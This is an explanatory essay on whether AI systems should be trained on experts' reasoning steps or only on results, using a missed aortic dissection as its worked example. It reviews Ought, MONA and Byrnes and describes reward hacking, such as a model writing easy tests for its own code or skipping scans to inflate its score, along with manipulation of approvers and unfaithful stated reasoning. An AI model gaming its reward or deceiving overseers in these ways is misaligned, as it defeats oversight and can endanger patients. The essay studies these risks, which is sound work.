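# Should AI systems copy how experts reason or only match their results? The evidence from medical diagnosis

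## What copying the process and matching the result each mean

Developers can train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with process-based supervision, which gives it feedback on the steps it takes, or with outcome-based supervision, which gives it feedback only on its final answer or result. Similarly, a mathematics teacher can mark each line of a student's working or only the final answer.

Diagnosis is useful for comparing the two approaches because researchers have studied how physicians reason since the 1970s, and developers now test AI systems against physicians. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, describe clinical reasoning as a probabilistic process that stays open to revision. A physician forms a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, and reorders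 it as test results arrive. Developers can build an AI system to follow the same steps, or they can require only that its diagnosis be right.

### How developers train a language model

Many AI systems that now attempt diagnosis are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the real continuation more likely. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started from a base version of GPT-4 that had been through only this stage. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may fine-tune it on worked examples, which means more prediction on a smaller and better chosen set of texts. They may also use reinforcement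 learning, in which the model writes many answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the software adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer that scored well. Process-based and outcome-based supervision differ in what this later training rewards.

People can give feedback on reasoning steps only if they can see them. Stated reasoning is the steps that a person or a model writes or says on the way to an answer. In models, it is usually called "chain of thought". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models that generate and compare several answers in a chain of thought before giving a final one have become mainstream since January 2025. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, which it may not. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) points to a growing literature on models that give correct answers with unfaithful reasoning.

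The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the two kinds of feedback into symbols. An outcome reward is a single number:

$$R_{\text{out}} = 1 \text{ if the final answer is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A process reward adds up a score for each of the $T$ steps:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

The outcome reward takes little work to produce wherever a computer can check the answer, but a score of zero doesn't show which step went wrong. The process reward does, but someone has to score every step, and a model can exploit badly specified step scores. To save labour, developers often train a second model to do the scoring. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, and a process reward model scores each step.

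Real systems often combine copying the process with matching the result. The research organisation Ought treats the two as ends of a spectrum. It favours supervising the process because outcome measures can be gamed and many long tasks have no outcome to measure. A question-answering system, for example, could learn from human demonstrations how to write search queries, pick extracts and summarise them. If its developers kept those steps but let the system learn whatever queries lead to highly rated answers, it would move towards the outcome end.

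### A patient with chest and back pain

An invented patient illustrates the differences. A 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with severe chest pain that began suddenly and has spread to his back. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows changes that suggest the heart muscle is short of blood. His blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is slightly high. The emergency doctor diagnoses a heart attack. Hours later, a CT scan shows a torn aorta.

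The medical name is aortic dissection. The inner layer of the body's main artery tears, and blood forces the layers of the wall apart. *Under the Radar* describes the classic symptom as sudden tearing pain that moves from the chest to the back. Delay is dangerous. *Delayed Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection* gives the traditional death rate as 1% to 2% an hour, based on data from the 1950s. It also gives a 2022 registry figure of 0.5% an hour over the first two days for patients with a tear near the heart who have no operation. Treating the condition as a heart attack adds to the danger, because the blood-thinning drugs doctors give for heart attacks raise the risk of bleeding in surgery.

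His doctor's mistake is common. Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, searched the records of 630,275 emergency visits in southern Sweden and found 98 new cases of aortic dissection or closely related conditions. Emergency doctors had missed 16 of them. In 7 of those, the working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attack.

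### Steps, verdicts and outcomes

"Matching experts" can refer to three targets. The first is the expert's steps: what the doctor noticed, which conditions came to mind, and which tests followed. The second is the expert verdict, meaning the diagnosis or decision the expert gives, which may be wrong. The third is the patient outcome, meaning what later turns out to be true of the patient or happens to them. For the man with chest pain, the expert verdict is a heart attack and the patient outcome is a torn aorta.

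In the experiments that made process-based supervision well known, verdict and outcome rarely differ. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used primary-school problems whose answers are whole numbers, so a program could compare the model's answer with the correct one. Medicine has few such answer keys. Developers use the term "ground truth", which *The problem with the 'truth'* (Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the reference standard behind the labels on the training data. If a radiologist labels the scans, the model learns to reproduce that radiologist's opinions, including the mistaken ones.

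This is ordinary practice. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets that developers had used to test AI on images of the eye. The reference answer typically came from experienced people grading the same image that the AI had read. One grader labelled 29 of the datasets, two graders labelled 43, and the developers did not report the number of graders for about a third. For chest X-rays, *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* found that a majority vote was more consistent than a single reader, but the majority votes of two panels of radiologists still frequently disagreed on several major findings.

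Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, examines this problem in bone marrow samples, where a diagnosis of the blood cancer myeloma depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the total. Experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently. When a majority vote decides the label, the data no longer record that the cell was doubtful. A model that scores 94% against such labels agrees with a particular group of specialists 94% of the time, but it may not classify 94% of the cells correctly.

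Knowing how often a model agrees with clinicians can leave its accuracy uncertain. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed part of HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which clinicians' opinions are the only standard of truth. Two clinicians and the model GPT-4.1 had each judged whether 5,105 answers were factually accurate. All three agreed on 3,380 of them, or 66.2%. Even if they were right every time they agreed, the model could be right about all the remaining answers or none, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%. The benchmark's developers had reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, which is compatible with either extreme. Kaul and Khurshid also found that, of 789 evaluations of language models that nominally dealt with treatment, 702 relied on guidelines or human judgment.

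A model trained on doctors' diagnoses can therefore learn their errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that badly measured health data can lead algorithms to reproduce existing errors and even magnify them. A model trained on the first diagnoses of the 16 Swedish patients whose aortic disease was missed would have learned from every label to miss it too.

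Patient outcomes avoid this fault but are harder to get. The Swedish researchers had to search registers for anyone who received the diagnosis, or died of the condition, within 30 days of the visit. For some diseases, follow-up does little to show whether the diagnosis was right. In endometriosis, tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere in the body. Deslandes and colleagues considered using later improvement in symptoms to confirm it, but noted that the symptoms do not match the severity of the disease. Surgery can confirm it, though surgeons overlook some lesions and operate mostly on patients they already suspect of having it.

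### Marking a lucky answer and an unlucky one

Suppose two AI systems assess the man before his CT scan. System A diagnoses a torn aorta, reasoning that his troponin is high and that a tearing aorta releases troponin. But troponin comes from heart muscle, and the same reasoning would misdiagnose many ordinary heart attacks as torn aortas. System B lists heart attack, torn aorta and a clot in the lung as possibilities. It treats the sudden onset and back pain as evidence for a torn aorta, and the ECG and troponin as evidence for a heart attack. Because heart attacks are far more common, it ranks heart attack first and torn aorta second, and it advises a CT scan before anyone gives him blood thinners.

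| Source of the feedback | System A: right answer, bad reasoning | System B: wrong answer, good reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based, using the CT result | Full reward | No reward |
| Outcome-based, using the emergency doctor's diagnosis | No reward | Full reward |
| Process-based, from an expert who has not seen the CT | Marks the troponin step wrong | Approves every step |
| Process-based, from an expert who has seen the CT | Marks the troponin step wrong | May mark the final ranking wrong |

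Even with the best possible label, outcome-based supervision rewards the false belief about troponin and gives no reward to the system whose advice would have found the tear. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge the first problem in mathematics, where automatic checking gives full credit to solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. The second problem barely exists in mathematics, because if every line of a calculation is correct, so is the answer. But a diagnosis rests on probabilities, so a physician can weigh the evidence properly and still be wrong about the patient.

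For that reason, process-based feedback in medicine depends on what the marker knows. Uesato and colleagues showed their markers the reference solution and counted a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the right solution without undoing it. An expert who applied that rule knowing the CT result might well mark System B's ranking as a mistake, even though it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Ought makes the same distinction for business decisions, between choices that look good in foresight and those that look good in hindsight.

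### What counts as the same process

Process fidelity is how closely a system's steps match an expert's. The term has at least three senses, and evidence that a system matches experts in one sense is weak evidence that it matches them in the others.

Copying the process, in the most demanding sense, means carrying out the same hidden mental operations as the expert. An experienced physician may recognise a torn aorta almost at once by comparing the patient with an illness script, a stored mental picture of who gets a disease, what goes wrong and how it shows. The system would need something inside it that did the same job. Feedback on written steps cannot guarantee that, because it applies only to the text. Ought observes that the internal parts of a neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, always take whatever values make the whole network perform well, even when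 the network is trained to produce a list of human steps.

In a weaker sense, copying the process means only producing the same written steps. Developers can pursue this directly by fine-tuning a model on solutions that people wrote, as Uesato and colleagues did in one arm of their study. Medicine has less material for this. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) cites a finding that medical training labels hold the know-what of clinical practice but not the know-how. For example, the label "torn aorta" on a scan doesn't record how anyone came to suspect a tear.

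In the third sense, the system takes steps that experts approve of, whether or not an expert would have taken them. In the work of Lightman and colleagues, a model wrote the solutions and people marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with a positive mark for steps that were correct and reasonable. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes such reasoning as "endorsed by humans". System B could pass this test even if it asked questions in an order that no emergency doctor uses. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) uses "process supervision" for both imitating human steps and rewarding steps that humans endorse. A claim that a model "reasons like a doctor because of process supervision" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two its developers used.

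### Reliability, transparency and trust

People who want AI to reason like physicians often expect this to make it more reliable, more transparent and more trusted, but these are separate questions. Reliability is how often the system is right about patients in the conditions where doctors will use it. It includes calibration, which in Gitau's example means that when a model gives 70% confidence to an answer, it should be correct about 70% of the time. Transparency is whether a person can find out what produced the answer, so stated reasoning adds to it only as far as it reflects how the system reached that answer. Trust is how far a doctor or patient relies on what the system says.

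A simple checklist shows that a method can be transparent before anyone knows how reliable it is. The aortic dissection detection risk score gives one point each for a high-risk medical history, high-risk pain and high-risk examination findings. Doctors order a CT scan if the total is two or more, or if it is lower and a blood test called D-dimer is positive. Anyone can work through the rule by hand, so it is about as transparent as a diagnostic method can be, but researchers still had to test it on patients to learn how reliable it was. Schönbeck and colleagues could apply it to 59 of their 98 cases, and it would have sent 55 for a scan and missed 4. Because all 59 had aortic dissection, the count doesn't show how many people without it the rule would also send for a scan.

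A doctor's trust in a diagnostic system is useful only when it matches the system's reliability. A doctor who ignores a reliable system loses its help, but trusting an unreliable one may lead them to give blood thinners to a man with a torn aorta. A fluent explanation can make this second mistake more likely if it raises the doctor's confidence without improving the diagnosis. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when one's own evidence should have overruled it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, and people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. A good average record is therefore a poor guide to how much a doctor should rely on the system for a particular patient,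 especially one with a condition that turned up in 98 of 630,275 visits.

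## Arguments from alignment theory and philosophy

Much of the case for supervising reasoning steps comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Those arguments mostly concern future systems that might act over long periods and outwit the people checking them. Philosophers of medicine have debated a more immediate question, whether a doctor may rely on a system that nobody can explain. Medicine is a hard case for both debates because data on patient outcomes can be late, missing, or skewed in one direction.

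### Ought's case for supervising steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made an early case for process-based supervision in 2022 on behalf of Ought, which was then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They wanted developers to break a task into parts that people understand and to supervise each part, instead of optimising the whole system on its final results.

They argued first that judging a system's reasoning works where outcomes are unavailable, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Outcomes can also be slow or missing in medicine. The Swedish researchers who counted missed aortic dissections had to follow patients for 30 days, and no later event reliably confirms endometriosis. A senior doctor could assess the reasoning in either case the same afternoon. But doctors learn what good reasoning looks like partly from how their patients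 fare, so experts may have had few outcomes to learn from in the same cases where developers have none. A doctor who sends home a man with a torn aorta, for example, may never hear what happened to him.

Ought's longer-term argument was that a system trained on an outcome measure may find ways to raise the measure without doing the job, which Ought thought could be catastrophic with very capable systems. A milder version could arise in medicine. If a diagnosis counts as correct whenever no different diagnosis appears within 30 days, a system can improve its score by recommending fewer scans, since a tear that nobody looks for may never enter the register. Supervising the system's reasoning steps removes that incentive but still rewards steps that please whoever marks them.

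Ought also expected developers to find it hard to leave an architecture once they had settled on it, and much harder if it was outcome-based. This is a forecast, and Ought said it was unclear which kind of system would prevail. Medicine offers one reason to take the forecast seriously, because a hospital that stores only diagnoses and outcomes cannot later recover the reasoning that led to them.

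A reader of Ought's post objected, suggesting that human brains are themselves mostly outcome-based and fairly inscrutable, although people do monitor their own thinking and explain it to others. If so, an AI that copied the steps an expert can explain might capture only a small part of the expertise.

### Approving a plan before anyone carries it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed another version of the idea in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). People would ask an AI only to plan a task, not to carry it out, and would reward the plan if it made sense to them, however well it later worked. The system could get an undeserved reward only by fooling the person reading the plan, and it would gain nothing by tampering with events in the world.

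Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, reconstructed the procedure after a long exchange with Karnofsky. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI thinks in isolation, without internet access or human contact.
2. It proposes a step in the outside world, such as sending an email.
3. For a small fraction of proposals, people stop the process and judge how reasonable the step looks, without carrying it out.
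4. The training software uses that judgment to adjust only the thinking the AI did since its previous step.

Byrnes says that process-based supervision, in Karnofsky's sense, does not require anyone to see the system's reasoning, so five hours of private brainstorming followed by one proposed email would still count. He at first found the name close to "a shell game", because each visible step is itself the outcome of a hidden process. For the man with chest pain, a senior doctor would judge the advice "CT scan before blood thinners" before anyone ran the scan, and that judgement, not the scan result, would be used to train the system. Such a system could give excellent advice for reasons that no physician would recognise.

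Researchers at Google DeepMind later developed the idea into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it, a system at step $i$ learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what may happen next, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than one that shrinks later rewards. Their method drops everything in the brackets and puts a person's foresight in its place:

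$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training does not credit an action for later rewards, but the overseer can look as far ahead as they like when making this estimate.

Non-myopic approval is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps, at least two of which are useless alone but earn a high reward together. It prevented such cheating in three simulated tasks. In one, a model wrote tests for its own code, and ordinary training had taught it to write easy ones. A diagnostic system that chooses medical tests and then names the disease could cheat in a similar way. If it is rewarded for agreeing with the test results, it can learn to skip a CT scan that might contradict a diagnosis of heart attack. With non-myopic approval, the reward for skipping the scan depends only on what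 a doctor thinks of that decision at the time.

This protection depends on keeping observed outcomes out of the approval, since Farquhar and colleagues found that the cheating could return when approval depended on them. A hospital could therefore lose the benefit by letting its reviewers read the scan report before they marked the advice. Late or missing outcomes don't harm this method, because it never uses them, but the reviewers' mistaken beliefs do. If they think a torn aorta is too rare to consider, they will approve blood thinners for the man, and no later step in the method will correct the error.

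The method also leaves the system with an incentive to manipulate its approver, for example by making a bad action look promising. It keeps the system from learning harmful strategies that people cannot follow, but also excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues cite as an example move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

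### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes accepts that process-based supervision solves a narrow problem. If training never rewards a system for the effects of its actions in the world, it cannot gradually reinforce small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence. But he thinks the method does very little about a massive problem, which is that a system may learn a goal that happened to go along with approval during training and then pursue it even when the results would not be approved. Karnofsky agreed that this could still happen under process-based supervision, but thought it noticeably less likely than trouble from training that rewards the pursuit of unintended outcomes.

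He feels more strongly about the loss of ability. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who has not followed the project can't tell. To steer the system, the auditor would have to pick out the one useful proposal from thousands of similar-looking ones, which could mean redoing much of the work.

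Proposals to gather information are especially hard to audit. An AI might ask to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, but the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. This objection matters for diagnosis, which consists largely of gathering information, but it seems weaker for a single emergency visit than for an aeroplane. Whether a CT scan is worthwhile depends mainly on the man's pain, ECG and blood tests, which a reviewer can read in a few minutes. For a patient with several chronic diseases and ten years of notes, the reviewer is closer to the position of Byrnes's auditor.

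Byrnes limits his claims. He assumes that future AI will learn by planning and trial and error, somewhat as a person does within a lifetime. For the systems that existed when he wrote, he says the penalty might be zero or even negative. He also worries that his objections have good answers he missed.

### Christiano's argument against mimicry

Karnofsky says he took his version mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had separately considered a simpler proposal in which the AI predicts what the user would do and does that. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano grants that such a "copycat" has an obvious appeal, since it seems never to do anything its user wouldn't. He sets aside the objection that people may be bad at the task, because the AI could imitate a person who already has help from another AI. His own objection is that machines and people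 have different abilities.

His example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The person it copies succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By many natural measures, its best imitation is to fail every time. One of these measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the robot's probability $q(x)$ of each behaviour $x$ with the person's probability $p(x)$:

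$$D = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

If the robot always fails, $D = \ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3. Stacking the blocks slowly is the only behaviour anyone wants from the robot, but the measure rules it out. The person never stacks them slowly, so $p(x)$ is zero for that behaviour, and $D$ is infinite if the robot ever does it.

The same thing can happen in diagnosis. Imagine a specialist who sends 5% of patients with chest pain for a CT scan, choosing those who look grey, sweat and can't lie still. A language model reads only the typed notes, which don't record these signs. If nothing else in the notes separates the two groups, the model's best guess for each patient is that the specialist would not order a scan. It would agree with the specialist 95% of the time but find none of the aortic tears. A safer system would do something the specialist never does, such as asking every patient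 six more questions.

Imitation needs no patient outcomes, so delayed or missing outcome data do not affect it. Without outcomes, though, an imitating system cannot detect when the person it copies is wrong. As a remedy, Christiano suggests maximising either the results the person was aiming at or a rater's score for how well the actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The second option is close to rewarding steps that experts approve of, and the slow robot could do well under it.

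Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. A diagnostic system trained this way could pose no such risk and still fail to detect torn aortas.

### Do steps teach more than answers?

These arguments all concern what a system has an incentive to do. A separate mathematical literature is about how many examples a system needs in order to learn. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, marking every step has only a small advantage over marking just the end result, even though the extra marks seem like they should teach more.

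They consider a collection of past cases, each with up to $H$ steps, in which the record shows either a reward for every step or only the total. Their method looks for a set of step scores whose sums best match the recorded totals, then fills in the missing step rewards with those scores. After that, a developer can use any algorithm designed for step-by-step feedback. With $n$ cases, the error in the estimated value of a new strategy is at most about

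$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules under consideration, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $C$ measures how well the old cases cover what the new strategy would do. For a fixed error, the number of cases required therefore grows with $H^3$. This is the meaning of the phrase "up to polynomial factors in the horizon". With 20 steps, $H^3$ is 8,000, while a quantity that doubled at every step would pass a million.

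The result is surprising because errors can cancel. A scoring rule might overvalue the questions a doctor asked, undervalue the choice of test, and still get the total right. The proof shows that this can't happen often if many cases pass through the same situation. Patients reach and leave the point of "CT scan under consideration" by different routes. If the errors before that point varied much, they would not consistently cancel the errors after it, and the totals would be wrong.

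The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The recorded outcome is the exact sum of the true step rewards.
- The true scoring rule is among those the method considers.
- The description of each situation contains everything relevant to what happens next.
- The old cases include the choices the new strategy would make, often enough to learn from.

The last of these is the coverage condition. If a new system would scan low-suspicion patients ten times as often as the doctors in the records did, $C$ is at least 10. If those doctors never scanned such patients, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Covering single choices is much easier than covering whole sequences. A strategy twice as likely as the doctors to make each of ten independent choices has a ratio of 2 for any one of them, but 1,024 for the full sequence.

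This limits what we can conclude about language models from the theorem. When a model writes one token at a time, each situation includes all the text so far, so the final situation is the whole sequence. In discussing a common training method, Jia and colleagues note that the easier condition becomes the harder one in this case. A growing medical record has much the same structure.

The theorem also concerns only total reward. A developer can satisfy its first assumption by giving one point for a correct final diagnosis and nothing for any earlier step. A system that reaches the diagnosis through a false belief about troponin would then get a perfect score. Two systems can therefore be equally efficient at earning reward but differ in their reasoning or transparency.

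Delayed outcomes fit the theorem, since those cases join the collection later. Missing outcomes are harmless only if they are missing at random. But doctors scan the patients they already suspect of having a tear, so the tears they don't suspect are the most likely to lack an outcome, and coverage fails where it matters most. Biased outcomes break the first assumption. If some torn aortas are recorded as heart attacks, more data will make the system more confident in the wrong scores.

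Jia and colleagues also examined a way to derive step scores from outcomes. A developer stops a solution partway, has the model finish it many times, and compares the results that follow a particular next step with the average of all results from that point. The researchers proved that this difference, called the advantage, can be used in place of true step rewards. A computer can restart a mathematics problem from the same point many times, but nobody can do this with a patient. A medical developer would therefore need a simulator, and its mistakes would carry over into the step scores.

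### When steps do help

The near-equivalence found for learning from old records can fail badly when a system learns by trying things out. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia et al., 2025), the same three researchers and Fan Chen constructed a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes alone takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward at each step, it grows roughly with the square of that number. They also gave an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone in many other problems, so the exponential gap is a worst case. They mention clinical trials, where outcomes appear only after a complete course of treatment. Each attempt there involves a patient, so even a much smaller gap could mean experimenting on many more patients.

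The comparison changes again if the learner sees an expert's steps instead of marks on its own steps. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model this in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. An unknown rule takes a string of symbols, adds the next one, and repeats this $T$ times. The last symbol is the answer. One learner sees only questions and answers, and another also sees every symbol in between. Both must then predict the answers to new questions.

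Using this model, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that a learner who sees the steps needs a number of examples that does not depend on $T$. For a learner who sees only answers, the number may stay constant, grow in proportion to $T$, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules. The result holds for families with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a family of rules can fit. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that, even for simple rules, answers alone may contain enough information to learn from while a computer has no quick way to use it, an obstacle that visible steps can remove.

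This is the best theoretical support for copying an expert's process, but it assumes that the visible steps produced the answer. A physician's notes include only some of the steps and are often written afterwards, and it takes evidence to establish whether the stated reasoning matches the actual reasoning. The model also assumes that the expert's answer is correct, so it doesn't help when the expert's verdict and the patient's outcome differ.

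Another reason to check a model's reasoning steps is shortcut learning, in which the model uses a cue that predicts the answer in its training data but has no medical bearing on it. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that outcome-based training will favour such a cue if it already predicts the reward and is easier to learn than the real reasoning. More data of the same kind won't remove the resulting error. If the cue works for a share $\eta$ of the kinds of case the system will meet, and the average error on the rest is at least $\delta$, the overall error is at least $(1-\eta)\delta$, or 5% when $\eta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.5$.

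Hospital records contain many possible cues. Because doctors order CT scans for patients they suspect of having a torn aorta, the order itself predicts the diagnosis. A system could learn to rely on the order and do well on past cases, but it would be useless to a doctor deciding whether to order a scan. Chen, Zhang and colleagues contend that marking each step of the system's reasoning would expose this reliance, since a cue can't generate a valid chain of reasoning. That is a strong assumption, because a fluent model might pick the answer from the cue and then write plausible steps towards it. Their argument allows for imperfect markers, provided the markers' blind spots differ from the model's. In medicine, the people who mark the steps may have the same training and blind spots as the people who supplied the labels.

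### Accuracy or reasons

The philosophical dispute starts from existing systems whose workings are opaque. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. Medical theories about causes have often turned out wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this uncertain, showing that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it reaches its results.

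In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma use the theory of knowledge to reach a similar view about trust. On their account, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable method produced it, even if the doctor can't follow the computation. Evidence of reliability can come from technical checks, robustness tests, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. But they argue that a justified belief in the result doesn't by itself justify acting on it, and doctors still have to deliberate about what to do.

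Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that opaque systems fail patients even when accurate. Patient-centred medicine asks doctor and patient to share information and decide together. A doctor who can only report that a very accurate machine recommends surgery has little to share, and the patient cannot weigh the recommendation against their own priorities.

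London's argument is persuasive for aspirin because trials could measure whether it relieved pain. It is weaker for a diagnostic system whose developers tested it against doctors' labels, because those labels may repeat the doctors' mistakes. Durán and Jongsma accept several kinds of evidence, so they have more to rely on when outcome data are scarce. But one of those kinds is expert knowledge, which may have the same bias as the labels.

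Bjerring and Busch's objection does not depend on outcomes, so it can be raised even when no accuracy figure exists. Its force depends on what the doctor has to explain. If an opaque system flags the man with chest pain, his doctor can still tell him that his pain began suddenly and spread to his back, and that a scan would show whether the artery is torn. Those are good reasons for a scan whatever produced the flag. The objection is stronger when the system's output is the only reason for a risky treatment.

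### What only data can settle

Whether to reward steps or outcomes in a given part of medicine depends partly on which signal contains more error, and no theorem establishes which one does. For aortic dissection, only one of the two error rates is available. A system trained on the first diagnoses in the Swedish study would have received the wrong label for 16 of the 98 patients with the disease.

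The other half is how often experts approve reasoning that leads to the wrong diagnosis, or reject reasoning that leads to the right one. To measure this, researchers could give experts the records of those 98 patients up to the moment of the first diagnosis, ask them to approve or reject each step, and compare their judgments with what the scans later showed. They would also need to include many patients whose chest pain had some other cause, because an expert who approved a scan for everyone would appear to make no mistakes on the 98.

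## What physicians say while they diagnose

Anyone who wants an AI system to follow a physician's steps must first know what those steps are. Since the early 1970s, researchers have tried to find out by asking physicians to talk while they work on a case, or to explain their reasoning afterwards. The researchers hoped to find a procedure that experts use and beginners lack, and that medical schools could teach.

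### The first recordings

Two groups, at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada, began studying how doctors diagnose at about the same time. The Michigan State work became famous through *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), a book by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that both groups watched experienced doctors and students interview standardised patients, who present the same illness in the same way every time. At Michigan State the doctors thought aloud during the interview. At McMaster they watched a video of it afterwards and described what they had been thinking, a technique called stimulated recall. Sprafka's doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization on Certain Aspects of Medical Problem Solving* (1973), reports that the Michigan State group used recall too.

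Both groups found that doctors had several possible diagnoses in mind within a few minutes, and then gathered information to confirm them or rule them out. Researchers named this the hypothetico-deductive method. A doctor who meets the man with chest pain might think almost at once of a heart attack, a torn aorta and a clot in the lung, and then ask whether the pain has moved, because the answer helps to tell them apart.

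But the students did the same thing. Norman, who worked on the McMaster studies, writes that experts' hypotheses were better but no more numerous and no quicker, and that the accuracy of those early ideas strongly predicted the final diagnosis. *Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (Neufeld, Norman and colleagues, 1981) compared students at several stages with practising doctors and found that most measures of the reasoning process were unrelated to level of training, although diagnosis and treatment improved with it. The only process measure that rose with both training and results was a score for the content of the hypotheses. Elstein's later account, *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002), differs a little in describing some novices as struggling to get beyond collecting data.

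Nierenberg, Jennings and Nair (2020), in *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History*, write that the most important factor in whether a doctor reaches the right diagnosis is whether it is on the doctor's first list of possibilities. But a doctor can think of the right diagnosis and still not settle on it. Joseph and Patel compared physicians who knew a case's field well with physicians who knew less about it. Both groups picked out the important findings and thought of the correct diagnosis, but the less knowledgeable group could not eliminate the alternatives. Some students in Sprafka's dissertation also thought of the right answer and then dropped it.

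The recordings also revealed mistakes that a reviewer would miss if they saw only the physician's questions. Sprafka retells a case from Elstein and Shulman in which a physician had decided that a patient's illness was hysterical and not physical. He then asked routine questions but never used the answers, which counted against this idea.

### Why success on one case is a poor guide to the next

The other main finding from Elstein's group, which they called content specificity, was that doing well on one case does little to predict doing well on another. The correlation between a person's scores on two cases was typically between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means no prediction and 1 means perfect prediction. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other accounts for, which here is only 1% to 9%. Schmidt and Mamede (2020) add in *How cognitive psychology changed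 the face of medical education research* that the effect appears even when both cases come from the same specialty.

This low correlation weakened the case for a general diagnostic skill. If accuracy depended mainly on such a skill, a doctor who had it should do well on chest pain, rashes and anaemia alike. The correlation alone doesn't rule the skill out, because a score on a single case is noisy and would predict little even if some general skill existed. But the researchers had also failed to find any procedure that separated experts from students, so both lines of evidence suggested that accuracy depended on knowledge of the particular disease. Elstein and Schwarz concluded that accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of content. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes the evaluation specialist Christine McGuire, who in 1985 called the general skill a "chimera"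 that examiners kept pursuing despite many studies with the same result.

Content specificity also determines how many cases a fair test needs. If scores on any two cases have a correlation of $r$, a standard formula gives the number of cases $n$ needed for an average score with reliability $R$:

$$n = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

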